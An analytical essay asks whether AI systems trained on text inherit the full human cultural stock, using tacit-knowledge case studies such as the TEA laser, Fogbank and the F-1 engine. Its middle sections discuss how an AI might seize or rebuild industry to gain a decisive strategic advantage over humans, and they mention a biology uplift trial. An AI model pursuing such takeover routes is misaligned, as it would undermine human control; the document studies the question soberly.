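# Accumulated culture as physical capital, institutions and supply chains

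## The argument and the reply

Cumulative culture is the skills, tools and practices that each generation inherits, improves and passes on, and that together exceed what any one person could invent. Many researchers who study human evolution think it explains humanity's power over the world better than individual cleverness does. The idea has entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because language models are programs trained on a large part of what people have written. If human power comes from culture, a model might seem to gain that power from its training. Some object that most of the inheritance lies in factories, trained people, networks of firms and working institutions, so a system trained on everything ever written would still lack most of it. Others answer that capable agents with the blueprints could quickly rebuild the missing parts or use the ones that already exist.

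### Starving where others lived well

The standard illustration of cumulative culture comes from the Arctic. In 1845 the British explorer Sir John Franklin took two ships to find the Northwest Passage, and ice trapped him at King William Island, in northern Canada. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe this as the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration, with a picked crew, an extensive library and food for three years. When the food ran short, the men tried to walk out. All 129 of them died, Boyd writes in *Culture*, mainly of starvation and scurvy, and lead from the tinned food may have made things worse. Yet the Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for centuries, and the name of the island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought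 out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

The Inuit had a great deal to learn. Their winter footwear alone had five layers. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter opened its breathing hole in the ice, smelled the hole to check that the seal still used it, and probed the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He then tethered a bit of down over the gap and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich estimate in *The cultural evolution of technology* that an Inuit technology manual would run to hundreds of pages, and that a competent Inuit would need four more volumes of similar length on natural history, social rules, language and beliefs.

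No Inuit wrote or designed all that. Someone who copies a decent bow starts close to a good design, where about half of all small random changes are improvements, which is far better odds than starting from nothing. If hunters copy the best bow in the village and the sinew plaiting of the best hunter next door, the next generation's bow can be better without anyone having had an idea. Accidents help too. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak for shooting with a copy of a European ship's rudder, which worked badly. Younger hunters made worse copies, hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and found that they could now fire a gun without the kayak veering off. Small changes over fifty years produced the modern kayak keel.

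People can also keep a practice going without knowing why it works. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, which contains cyanide. Leaching and toasting make the root edible, but the small doses that do lasting harm are too weak to taste. A cook could therefore write down the steps but not the reason for them.

Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue instead that humans succeed because they can reason about cause and effect and improvise, with learning from others as an aid. Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, and deny only that this is enough to explain human success. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and learning bots build virtual artefacts on a computer. Individual reasoning played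 an important part in innovation, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person did in the same time.

Franklin's fate is good evidence that clever and desperate people cannot reinvent such a body of skill in two years. It is weaker evidence for more specific claims, because Amundsen had a far smaller party to feed, and scurvy and lead would impair anyone's ingenuity. The case also doesn't test whether the crew could have learned these skills by reading, since the ship's library had no detailed manual of them. How well the crew would have done with one is more or less the question at issue for AI.

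### From reading to power

The argument about AI has three steps:

1. Humans dominate the planet through cumulative culture rather than individual brainpower.
2. A language model absorbs culture by reading, and it reads far more than any person could.
3. Therefore it inherits the source of human power.

Grant the premises and the conclusion still does not follow, because "culture" changes its meaning between them. In the premise about human dominance it covers everything a society hands down. In the premise about reading it covers only what someone wrote down. A society hands culture down in at least five forms:

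- Text, in a broad sense that takes in drawings, data and computer code. Another name for it is codified knowledge.
- Skill in people. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people have but have not written down, or cannot fully write down, and which is why written instructions often fail to pass on a skill.
- Equipment: machines, buildings, power plants, roads. Economists call these physical capital, meaning produced goods that people use to make other goods.
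- Networks of firms, where each supplier can make something that its customers cannot.
- Institutions, meaning the rules, and the habits of enforcing and obeying them, that let strangers trade, invest and cooperate.

Reading transfers only the first of these. Texts can describe the other four, sometimes in great detail, but someone who reads a description of a steel mill does not then own one or know how to run it.

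In practice, objects can spread between cultures without the skills to use them. Archaeologists have found a Norse chess piece at an Inuit site in the high Arctic and an Inuit hunting implement in a Norse settlement in Greenland, according to *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland*, yet the Norse never took up the harpoon and Inuit hunters never played chess.

### How far the published versions go

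Three texts come close to this objection, but none makes it in full. They differ on what someone who had read everything would still lack.

The philosopher Neil Levy, writing before large language models existed, thinks it is embodied skill, but he mentions this only in an endnote. *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy 2016) is mainly about a different mistake, which he calls the Martian model after the film in which a stranded astronaut survives by applying science. He argues that people fear superintelligent machines because they falsely believe that intelligence made humans powerful. One of his examples is Robert Burke's party, which set out across Australia in 1860 and was extremely well equipped, according to Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*. Its members copied Aboriginal people they had watched grinding the seeds of the nardoo plant and mixing the powder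 with water, but they had missed that the seeds must first go into the fire. The food filled them, but it depleted their vitamin B and probably hastened their deaths.

Levy sees no obstacle in principle to machines acquiring culture, and imagines an AI gleaning human techniques from digitised journals, newspapers and novels. He adds in the endnote that if some know-how does not reduce to knowledge of facts, books will not convey it, though an AI with a suitable body could still pick it up. His reassurance rests instead on the claim that collective inquiry works better among people who think differently, so AIs would have a reason to keep humans flourishing. This looks like the weakest part of the paper, since it requires that simulated diversity be worse than the real kind or take more resources. Levy admits that this might be false, and that he has offered nothing like a decisive argument.

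Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts addresses equipment and institutions more directly in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can get drinks from across the oceans. She attributes Bob's advantage to other people's accumulated discoveries and to better coordination. A factory, for example, lets its owner use the intellectual work of the people who built it, even if no explicit record of that work exists. Grace adds that what people can get from society depends on whether others hire them, pay them, listen to them and recognise their rights, and that humans may choose not to do any of this for AI systems.

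Her view also implies that someone twice as clever as everybody else gets a bigger share of the same technology, rather than technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

But Grace's best guess is that AI systems would extract information from humanity's stockpile more easily than people do, and coordinate better, which could leave them in a stronger position than the simple story about intelligence implies. She also allows that a large number of AI systems, together more capable than a great many people, could make great progress. She is arguing against the idea that a few somewhat superhuman systems would take over quickly.

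The forum essay *Limits to Learning* argues that an AI would lack data that nobody has yet collected. Once a learner has imitated everything it can, it has to learn by trial and error, which is slow in the real world. AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human Go in days because it could generate practically unlimited data by playing itself. An AI cannot practise taking over the world this way, so a lone AI would very probably fail in public before it succeeded. The essay is about information and makes no argument about factories; it even considers a model that has exhausted all the information in human culture. It does not conclude that people are safe, because a group of AI agents that ran part of the economy could develop its own culture, and people could come to rely on it too heavily to withdraw. On human origins, the essay goes further than its sources by putting the difference in individual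 intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none", a claim Boyd and colleagues do not make.

### The reply

The simplest reply to the objection is that an agent can recover the other four forms of culture. With the drawings, the textbooks and many copies of itself, it can practise until it has the skill, and then make the equipment. If that is too slow, it can take over what already exists by buying, hiring, persuading or seizing.

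A more general reply is that human history is irrelevant to how AI will develop. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how abruptly advanced AI would arrive, and some commenters on their exchange agreed that accumulated knowledge was the bottleneck for humans but denied that it would be one for AI. Human limits on accumulation are mostly biological. People age, sleep and die, their minds grow less plastic, they cannot run copies of themselves, and they have to specialise because nobody lives long enough to learn everything. The first humans to build an industrial civilisation also had no earlier one to learn from. An AI system would avoid most of these limits, so it need not follow the human path, whether humans rose by reasoning better or by imitating each other better.

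Another commenter accepted the same account of human origins but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that going from no cumulative culture to some was a single enormous jump, which an AI that accumulates culture a little faster than people do would not repeat. Such an AI would end up as one more input to the human economy, like a brilliant professor whom employers can copy.

The reply from biology is strong where a lack of knowledge limits progress, so it seriously weakens the case for slow progress in *Limits to Learning*, although copies of an agent still need a world in which to run their trials. The reply is much weaker against the objection about factories and firms. Not dying greatly helps an agent learn how to build a power plant, but it doesn't make the concrete set any faster.

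### Three questions in one

Some of this is people answering different questions. "Could AI rebuild it?" contains at least three.

Can anyone recover practical know-how after the people and organisations that held it are gone? How long does building take once the know-how is there? And does anything need to be built if an AI system might be able to use existing industry?

A confident answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. If working out a lost process takes a year and building the plant takes three, an agent that works out the process a hundred times as fast finishes in a little over three years instead of four. One person may emphasize the hundredfold speed-up and another the three years, and both can be right about their own question while thinking they disagree. If the agent can instead order from a plant that is already running, neither figure matters much,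 at least at first.

These questions bear on whether an actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Levy describes much the same condition when he distinguishes machines that are merely cleverer than people from machines that control people's fate, as people control the fate of gorillas. If an actor must build its own industry before it can dominate, everyone else has time to notice and respond. An actor that works through existing industry avoids this delay but depends on the people who run that industry, who can stop cooperating. That dependence would end with what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, AI systems and physical infrastructure that could maintain and expand themselves with no living humans. Estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow bear mainly on how long it would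 take to build a new industry.

### Timing a recovery

Nobody can run the experiment directly, but some historical events approximate it. In the useful cases, a society lost one form of culture but kept the rest, and records show how long it took to recover, if it did.

*The cultural niche*, by Boyd and colleagues, describes a group that lost important tools and could not recreate them. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, a small isolated group in northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the possessions of the dead with them. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows and arrows, leisters (three-pronged fishing spears) or long heat-saving entrances on the snow houses. The group could not hunt caribou or efficiently catch the char that filled the streams. People remembered the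 lost tools but could not make them. Around 1862, Inuit who could make them arrived from Baffin Island, and the Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once. Their population, which had been falling, began to grow. The new kayaks resembled the broad Baffin Island type rather than the slim West Greenland type, which suggests that the Polar Inuit learned the skill from the visitors rather than reviving it from memory.

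Recovery did not happen in about forty years without teachers, but it was immediate once teachers arrived. Building time was not the obstacle, since someone who knows how can build a kayak quickly. Until the visitors came, there was also nobody to buy a kayak from.

Skill and equipment vanished together in this case, so it cannot show which loss mattered more. The group also had no written instructions, and it was small and shrinking, with few people to spare for experiments. Industrial cases in which the documents survived but the people or the plants did not are more informative about AI. For those cases, it also matters whether anyone still wanted the product, because a technology can stay lost for decades if nobody tries to bring it back, even if it would not have been hard to recover.

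Even a clean historical case measures only how long recovery took human beings. An agent that reads and experiments faster might recover know-how sooner than any historical team did, which would make the old figures too pessimistic about that, though less so about how long it takes to put up a building. The figures are also too optimistic in one respect, because the survivors in these cases had hands, neighbours and a lifetime of ordinary practical skill, and a program that had only the text would start with less.

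## Why written instructions often fail to pass on a skill

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell, and his best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall steers toward the side they are falling to. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gave the rule that, for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve should be a quarter as sharp. Every cyclist follows this rule, though hardly any have heard of it, and a child who memorised it would still be unable to ride.

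The child fails because nobody can do the sum in the time available. Other skills resist writing for different reasons, and the sociologist Harry Collins sorted them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't, by chance or by choice. They may be guarding a secret, or it may never occur to them that someone else needs telling.
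- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, like balance on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living there. Cycling through traffic takes this as well as balance, because the rider has to know what a driver's hesitation means in that town.

Text could pass on all relational knowledge, once someone works out what is missing. Whether it can pass on somatic knowledge depends on the reader. Polanyi's rule for balancing a bicycle is useless to a child, but an engineer could use it to program a robot bicycle, since a computer can do the calculation in time. Collins sees a limit for machines in collective knowledge. According to Taber's review of the book, Collins locates this knowledge in society rather than in individuals, and thinks it explains why humans, unlike animals or machines, can act in ways that depend on reading a social situation.

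Language models make it harder than it was in 2010 to defend the claim that text cannot pass on skills its writers are unable to put into words. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, a paper mainly about a laser, used the letter x in algebra as an example of a skill that nobody could reduce to rules. The letter means the same in chalk as in print, but a capital X may mean something else, and a complete list of such rules would never end. Nobody has written the list, yet language models use x correctly because they have learned from an enormous number of examples of people using it. A body of text therefore passes on more than its writers put into words, at least for practices that consist of writing. Text records far less of practices that involve hands and equipment.

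### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. Passing electricity evenly through dense gas is difficult because it tends to form a spark. The new laser, called the TEA laser for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure", was small and fairly cheap. Someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

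To trace how the skill spread, Collins interviewed scientists at the seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and later at the North American laboratories from which the skill had come. By then there was a considerable literature, and several people had tried to work from it, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. Apart from the inventors, the laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, someone went to work at another laboratory for a time. He heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both failed. One British laboratory gave up on its own laser and bought one.

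Scientists left some details out of their papers on purpose. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article proves you have done the thing but gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts also withheld details from visiting scientists by answering their questions but volunteering nothing, and the visitors couldn't ask about details they didn't know mattered.

The builders did not know that other details mattered. Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins describes a circuit diagram that shows a large capacitor joined to the top electrode by a line. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts this heavy part on the bench, which makes the lead too long. The lead's inductance (its resistance to a sudden change in current) is then too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the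 electrode.

Written information could also make the job look harder than it was. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British group had made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had made them from lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that this lack of contact between laboratories wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

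He does not claim that building the laser from written sources was impossible. He allows that someone might have reinvented it without the literature, since a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. He admits that the case suits his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that few of these scientists had learned its habits as students, and because the skill showed up in visible objects. By the time he wrote, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Scientists at an American university laboratory set out to follow it, and began by telephoning the people who had written it.

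### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A vibrating crystal rings, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had for about twenty years reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists wanted a material with such a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Experienced teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got beyond about 50 million, and some people in the West began to doubt the Russians.

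To measure a high Q, the experimenter has to hang the crystal so that hardly any of its vibration leaks into the thread. In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

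The Glasgow team kept going because they had watched the Russian scientist work and trusted him. In 1999 he came back with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Three weeks of working side by side, spread over about a year, had passed on a skill that two decades of publications had not.

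Much of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov would fit in a paragraph. He used fine silk thread where they had used steel piano wire, and he kept it very short. He made his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each one. He greased the thread with lard or by running it behind his ear, though the second method worked only for people with the right skin. He was also more patient. After a morning of getting the same figure, the Glasgow physicists would have been tempted to accept it, but he kept making tiny changes for days.

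The Moscow group had published some of this. Their book on the subject mentions pork fat and includes a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the drawing for a rough sketch, and nobody had words for the right amount of fat. An Australian group briefly mentioned an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so Checkhov's visits were not the only possible way to replicate the result, though they seem to have been the quickest for Glasgow.

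### Can weapons designers forget?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that, contrary to the common view, nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", because designing them takes skills that documents do not contain. If design stopped and nobody trained successors, those skills would die with the last designers, and a later programme would have to do something like inventing the weapon again.

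Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from how the atomic bomb spread. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, points out that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the most sophisticated in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they still took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project to copy the design, even with the help of scientists who had worked on it.

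The four years are a poor measure of tacit knowledge, though, because the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, which Mackenzie and Spinardi say took a massive effort. They also accept that people who took short cuts might make a crude device reasonably quickly. How slowly a newcomer learns a skill is only indirect evidence of how fast someone experienced would lose it, or how long relearning it would take. Better evidence for decay comes from countries that once had a skill, such as the United States, which struggled to relearn how to make Fogbank, a warhead material.

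Some disarmament scholars think states could use this decay. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the processes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

### Too expensive to write down

Some economists think that talk of tacit knowledge makes the problem sound deeper than it is. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, argue that people write knowledge down when the benefits outweigh the expense and effort. On this view, much of what others call tacit is knowledge that nobody has yet had a good enough reason to record. In some cases people did record it, and experts have absorbed the text so thoroughly that they no longer mention it.

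The laser fits this fairly well. One line could have told readers to keep the capacitor lead short, or that banister rail would do. Rivalry between laboratories partly explains why such details were left out, and a much fuller article did appear within a few years. Most of the sapphire case fits too, since silk, short threads and a rougher vacuum are all easy to describe. Collins recommends that scientific papers state how many attempts a result took, so that readers know how long to persist before giving up.

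But most of the effort often comes before the writing. Someone has to discover that inductance matters before anyone can write it down. One scientist who worked on the advanced version of the TEA laser told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. No amount of effort could have produced a complete manual at that point.

The weapons laboratories are harder for the economists to explain, because the benefits of codifying knowledge there were enormous. American designers had programs of up to a million lines running on the world's most powerful computers. The designers Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement, though designers have an interest in saying so. The country had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

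Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, object that a discussion of codification has to separate know-what, or knowledge about the world, from know-how, or skill. In the pork fat example, the instruction "Grease the thread lightly" is know-what. The know-how is the ability of one of the Glasgow physicists to tell from the faint band of grease on a crystal that there was slightly too little. More know-what, such as a photograph of a good band, can help someone acquire this skill, but they also need practice.

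A language model learns only from what people wrote down, so for AI it matters less than one might expect which side is right about what they could write down in principle. The economists' view does give some grounds for optimism, because cheaper writing and recording would turn more know-how into text, but only while the people who have the know-how are still around and willing to share it.

### Novices with an AI adviser

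Unlike a manual, a language model can answer questions and look at a photograph of an experiment to suggest what went wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps people with almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

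Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing human cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the internet group, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and it tended to get further through the steps of every task.

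After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI doing some harm or more than doubling the success rate. The trial was too small to give a more precise estimate because so few people finished anything difficult. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

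The result doesn't prove that AI can't convey practical skill. The trial measured how well novices do with a chatbot's advice, not how well an AI system could do with robot arms or by directing an experienced technician. The models also made mistakes that had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, they often gave incorrect sequences and reagents, and better models might not. Models have improved a good deal since mid-2025, but as of early October 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, so it didn't test how hard those would be to get.

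Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think this may be because demonstration conveys skills like sterile technique better than text does. More than half of the internet group also managed to grow cells without a teacher, given a good laboratory, eight weeks and as many attempts as they liked. The researchers had expected this to be hard, since people usually learn it from a mentor.

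### Watching and practising

An AI system that lacks a skill could learn it from recordings of people at work. Recordings have a big advantage over written instructions, because the person being filmed doesn't need to know which details matter. Film of Checkhov would have shown that he used silk, kept the thread short and ran it behind his ear. A photograph of a working TEA laser would have shown the position of the capacitor.

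Film leaves out force and touch, although instruments can capture some of that. The learner also has to work out which of the many visible details matter, and this requires recordings of failures as well as successes. Recording takes as long as the work itself, so the decisive week in Glasgow would have produced 90 hours of film for one technique. It also requires permission. Collins noticed that visitors to the laser laboratories could remember what they saw but could not take photographs, and firms whose profits depend on their know-how have at least as much reason to keep cameras out. Filming is impossible once the last people with a skill have died or retired.

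The alternative is trial and error, and the sapphire figures suggest how long that can take. With Checkhov's shortcut, each attempt takes about an hour and a quarter of pumping, then up to twenty minutes for a good crystal to ring down. A thousand attempts would therefore occupy one vacuum chamber for about two months, or ten chambers for about a week, even if hanging the crystal took no time. An agent that worked around the clock could go much faster than the Glasgow team did, but each parallel run needs its own chamber and crystal. A more capable agent might need fewer attempts, which could matter more than working faster. It could also start from the recordings and use its own trials to learn what they leave out.

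Simulation avoids these costs when the underlying science is good enough. It worked for AlphaGo Zero because the rules of Go are completely known. A scientist with four contradictory theories of how his laser worked couldn't have written a reliable simulator of it.

The money and time it takes to work out what instructions leave out depend mostly on how much each failed attempt uses up. Most of the money for a TEA laser went on mirrors and instruments that the builder could reuse after a failure. Cells have to divide before anyone can tell whether a culture is thriving, and thinking faster won't speed that up, though an agent could run a hundred dishes at once. In a chip factory, a batch of wafers spends months in production, which is one reason companies that build plants in new places send experienced engineers along with the manuals.

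## Industrial capabilities lost while the documents survived

Governments and companies sometimes stop making a product, keep the documents, and decide years later to make it again. These attempts are about the closest historical parallel to an AI system restoring an industry from the written record, although the people involved had much more than the record to work from.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. Outside experts think that it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, and that it sits between the warhead's two stages. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

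By then the agency had few records of the process, and almost everyone who had run it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Y-12 had dismantled the production facilities, except for a pilot plant that made small test quantities. NNSA knew this was risky and made a sensible plan. It would open a new plant by March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process, and would practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. It would also look into a substitute material.

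The new plant opened about a year late. Money for the pilot plant went to other warheads after 2003, and only some of the planned work there resumed. The agency shelved the substitute for Fogbank, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a nuclear test record and partly because the agency had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

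In March 2007 NNSA found that its final batches were bad. An emergency effort named Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent only $22 million of that on solving the production problems, $23 million on reviving the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby.

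Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the cause in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009, and The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises the account. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new plant's Fogbank was purer than the old, and an impurity in the old material turned out to be essential. The original process had happened to leave enough of it, though nobody had documented, tested or controlled the amount. The team then changed the process to put the impurity back.

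Anyone with a working TEA laser could have shown a visitor where the capacitor went. A retired Fogbank worker might have got the process right by doing it the old way, but probably couldn't have explained why it worked. Los Alamos and its sister laboratory in California had already started an archive of fading weapons know-how (Los Angeles Times, 1995), but it couldn't include facts that nobody had noticed.

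NNSA denies that it forgot anything. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints a statement in which the agency says it kept the recipe but had to rebuild a production line from nothing without most of the people who had built the first one. The Center, a disarmament group, blamed bad management, and the dates give that view some support. The plant opened a year late, and the warhead was late by almost exactly the same amount. If the plant opened around March 2006 and was making good Fogbank by spring 2008, as NNSA says, relearning the process took about two years, which is what the agency had allowed for.

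That makes the story less dramatic than it usually sounds, but two years of trials with a finished plant is still a long time for a material the same site used to make routinely. The plant was also Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments.

NNSA solved a similar problem with the B61 bomb much more cheaply. It no longer manufactured one critical material, and it spent $11 million on a failed attempt to develop an alternative. Then the military relaxed an outdated requirement, which made the original material acceptable, and NNSA took what it needed from B61s it was already dismantling.

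### A rocket engine from a museum

The F-1 engine lifted the Saturn V moon rocket, and 65 of them flew between 1967 and 1973, according to the Space.com article *Blast from the Past*. NASA kept the blueprints, contrary to popular belief, but there were reasonable doubts about whether anyone could use them. In 2009 *The Fog of War*, a Washington Examiner commentary on Fogbank, called it an open question whether the American government could still build a Saturn V, and quoted the view that much of the original work was more art than science.

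A few years later, a group of young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center studied the engine as a possible model for a new booster. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes their work. They had the drawings and data packages, but their generation had little experience with kerosene engines because the Space Shuttle's main engines burned hydrogen. They therefore removed the gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel and oxygen pumps, from an F-1 in storage at Marshall, and took another from an almost pristine engine that the Smithsonian had kept. They cleaned the parts, 3D-scanned them to make new computer drawings, and printed some replacements in metal.

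In January 2013 NASA engineers fired the generator, which produced about 31,000 pounds of thrust. Modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket* reports 11 firings.

They needed the hardware because the drawings described an engine slightly different from the ones that flew. Lee Hutchinson reported in Ars Technica in 2013 that workers had built each F-1 by hand and made adjustments that they often did not write down. A scan shows an adjusted part but not why someone adjusted it.

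The team revived only one component of the F-1. The aerospace company Dynetics was to go further with Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne, the successor to the engine's original maker, but the revival stopped because NASA chose to fly its new rocket with solid-fuel boosters. Nobody built a complete F-1, so the project doesn't show how much one would cost. It does show that engineers could still understand the engine after 40 years out of production.

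### Submarines and missiles after a gap in orders

Britain ordered its Astute-class attack submarines in 1997, after several years in which the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had little design work. Britain still operated nuclear submarines and had the drawings of earlier classes, and planners at first thought of the new boat as an update of an earlier one. But the yard's workforce had fallen from around 13,000 to around 3,000 since the end of the Cold War, and many of its designers and supervisors had left. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its own technical staff and handed responsibility for the design to the contractor, so it was poorly equipped to notice problems.

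The Astute submarine programme missed milestones. The yard was using three-dimensional design software on a submarine for the first time and could not produce detailed drawings fast enough for the people cutting steel. In 2003 the ministry agreed to put in about £430 million more. The contractor, BAE Systems, brought in experienced designers from Electric Boat, the American submarine builder, some of whom worked on the drawings from Connecticut. By 2009 the programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over budget. HMS *Astute* joined the navy in 2010.

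The gap in orders doesn't explain all of that. The price had been optimistic, the software was new, and the design differed greatly from the boat it was supposed to update. Studies of the programme by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, still treat the loss of experienced designers as a main cause. BAE's remedy was to look for people, which fits that reading.

Demand for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, returned suddenly when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By then the Pentagon had not ordered any for about eighteen years, and small foreign orders had kept only a little production going. In April 2022 the head of Raytheon's parent company told investors that some of the missile's parts were no longer sold anywhere, so engineers would have to redesign electronics in the seeker, the part that finds the target. The US Army ordered 1,300 missiles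 for about $625 million the following month.

Wes Kremer, who ran Raytheon, told the news site Defense One in 2023 that the company was restarting production of the Stinger missile from drawings made during the Carter administration. It had pulled test equipment out of warehouses and asked retired employees in their seventies to teach new workers how to assemble the missile. He expected deliveries from the 2022 order to begin only in 2026, mostly because of the time needed to set up the factory and train people. 3D-printing parts that workers made by hand might have been quicker, but it would have required redesigning the seeker and certifying the new version. Orders have kept coming, including one worth almost $700 million from NATO's procurement agency in 2024, and the Army is paying Raytheon and Lockheed Martin to develop competing replacements.

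### Film for old cameras

The remaking of Polaroid instant film went better than these military programmes, at least for its cost. Polaroid announced in February 2008 that it would stop making the film, and its last factory, at Enschede in the Netherlands, closed that summer. Florian Kaps, an Austrian who sold the film online, and André Bosman, a former engineering manager at the factory, bought its machines for about $3.1 million before anyone could scrap them. They rented part of the site, hired around ten former employees, and called the company the Impossible Project.

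The Impossible Project had the machines and the people who knew how to run them, but not the materials. Polaroid had made the light-sensitive negative in American plants that had since closed, and several of the chemicals were no longer available. The project therefore had to develop a new film with specialist manufacturers in Europe. Its first black-and-white film went on sale in March 2010, less than two years after the factory closed, and colour followed later that year.

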